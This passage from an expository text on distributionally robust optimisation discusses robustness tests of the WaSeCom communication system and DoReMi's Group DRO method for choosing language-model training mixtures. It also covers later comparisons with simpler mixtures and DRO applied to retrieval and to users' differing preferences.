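The tests of WaSeCom used CIFAR-10 images and sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The disturbances were channel noise and a standard attack called the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every part of the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. WaSeCom withstood them better than the systems it was compared with. For text, the gains are in BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences the received sentence shares with the original.

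None of these tests changed the task, because the right output after an attack or a burst of noise is still the original picture or sentence. The results therefore support using two ambiguity sets against noise, but they give no evidence about redefined labels, new classes or new questions.

A system that reconstructs its input has an advantage over one that sends only the features for a single classification, although it has to send a longer message. A reconstructed picture still has its colours, and a reconstructed sentence can be used to answer questions nobody thought of during training. The choice of score for the reconstruction still matters, because dropping "not" from a twenty-word sentence barely changes its BLEU score but reverses its meaning.

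### Choosing the training mixture for a language model

Language models avoid part of the problem because the input includes the task, as an instruction or a question. But their developers have to decide how much of each kind of text to train on without knowing what people will ask. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used Group DRO to make this choice, with domains such as Wikipedia, computer code and legal opinions as the groups.

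The domain with the highest loss, which ordinary Group DRO would favour, may simply be the least predictable one. Suppose a small model has a loss of 4.1 on chat logs and 2.6 on legal text, and a reference model of the same size reaches 4.0 and 2.0. The chat logs have the higher loss, but the legal text offers more room for improvement. DoReMi therefore uses the excess loss over the reference model, much as Liu and Yang searched for radio channels with a large gap to the optimum:

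$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\text{reference})\big],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of domain $i$ and the weights sum to 1. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model with Group DRO on the excess loss, and record the average weight of each domain over the run.
3. Discard both models and train a large model in the ordinary way on data mixed in those proportions.

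In the example, one update with step size 1 raises the weight of the legal text from 50% to 62%.

Xie and colleagues applied the method to The Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. They used two models with 280 million parameters to set each domain's share of the training data for a model with 8 billion. The two small models added 8% to the computation. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests rose by 6.5 points, and it matched the accuracy of the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

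Making the two small models larger did not always produce better weights. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's loss per token (a word or part of a word).

| Size of the models that set the weights | Loss on the worst domain | Average loss over domains |
|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 70 million | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
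| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

Xie and colleagues suspect that the Group DRO algorithm works less well for larger models. At 1 billion parameters, the robustly trained model was worse than an ordinary one on all 22 domains, yet the domain weights it produced still helped. So DRO was more useful here for choosing data than for training the final model.

With the default settings, every domain improved, even those that lost most of their weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text needs few examples, and that training on the rest carries over to other domains.

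The objective protects performance when the target is an unknown mixture of the 22 domains, but it offers no guarantee for other kinds of text. The five tests were not used to set the weights, so the gain on them is some evidence of wider benefit. But at least one, TriviaQA, draws on Wikipedia, which was in the training data, so it is closer to a new way of asking about known material than to a new task.

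### Later comparisons with simpler mixtures

The size of the gain depends heavily on the mixture DoReMi is compared with. The Pile's default weights were a rough guess. On a second collection, the GLaM data, Xie and colleagues started from equal weights, and the first round of DoReMi performed about as well as equal weights did. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched the performance of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

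In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. No existing method, including DoReMi, consistently had a lower average perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) than sampling equally from every source. They trace the problem to how each method estimates the effect of training on one source on the others. DoReMi's updates in effect assume that training on a source lowers only that source's loss. DoReMi's own results on The Pile contradict this, since the model improved on arXiv papers while seeing far fewer of them. However, the comparison is slightly unfair to DoReMi because it measures the average over sources, while DoReMi targets the worst excess loss.

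A simple rule also did best in a larger comparison. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) reimplemented nine ways of mixing data, including three versions of DoReMi. They trained models with up to 4.1 billion parameters and tested them on code, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. The best of the nine was UniMax, which spreads the training budget across sources as evenly as possible but limits how often any source may repeat.

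Three of their sources contain 440 billion tokens of web text, 58 billion of scientific papers and 5 billion of books. With a budget of 100 billion tokens and no repeats, UniMax uses all the books and 47.5 billion tokens from each of the other two. Sampling in proportion to size would use 87.5 billion tokens of web text, 11.5 billion of papers and 1 billion of books. UniMax came first both when data were plentiful and when they were scarce enough to need repeating. It needs no trial runs and no guess about future tasks. Held and colleagues could improve on it only by adding estimates of how useful each source is for the tasks they cared about, information that DoReMi deliberately does not use.

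DoReMi does better in comparisons from 2026, though they involve small models. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), it raised GPT-2 Medium's average over nine tests from 35.4% with equal weights to 36.5%, while the paper's own method reached 37.9%. *CausalMix* (2026) applied DoReMi to fine-tuning a model with half a billion parameters on 100,000 examples. The average score rose from 27.0 to 29.7, close to the best method's 29.9, but two thirds of the gain came from one of the six tests.

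*DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi beat the sources' natural proportions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. DoReMi's best score was 26.0%, and guessing among four answers gives 25%, so we can infer little from this about what the model had learned. DoReMi also improved text prediction in the larger of the two training runs.

The comparisons suggest that DoReMi often improves on a poor mixture and sometimes on an equal one, but that varied data may protect at least as well against unknown uses. None of them shows that minimising the worst loss over known domains prepares a model for a task absent from those domains.

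### Retrieval and human preferences

In a paper on contaminated training data, Li and colleagues list fine-tuning and alignment, which trains a model to behave as people want, among the newer uses of DRO. In these uses, the groups can be tasks or people instead of kinds of text.

Using group DRO to train a search model to find medical answers, legal cases and duplicate forum posts prepares it for a period when legal queries are much more common, but not for a change in what counts as relevant. For the query "vitamin C cures colds", a model trained to match topics will return pages that support the claim and pages that refute it, whereas a fact-checker wants only those that refute it. Adding the purpose to the query can help, but only if the model was trained on enough different purposes to learn what such instructions mean.

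When the task depends on users' preferences, different groups may want incompatible things. Suppose 80% of users prefer short answers and 20% prefer detailed ones, and a model that cannot tell them apart gives a short answer with probability $p$. The share of satisfied users is $0.8p+0.2(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1$, where the majority is always satisfied and the minority never is. Maximising satisfaction in the worse-off group gives $p=0.5$, so half of each group is satisfied and the overall share falls from 80% to 50%. If the users' preferences were part of the input, the model could satisfy everyone.

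The robust choice protects against a change in the mix of user preferences. If the share who want detail rises to 70%, the model that always gives short answers satisfies 30% of users, while the robust one still satisfies 50%. Annotators' mistakes can also receive extra weight, like other outliers. If the operator later decides that every answer must cite its sources, no weighting can recover that preference from comparisons between answers without citations.
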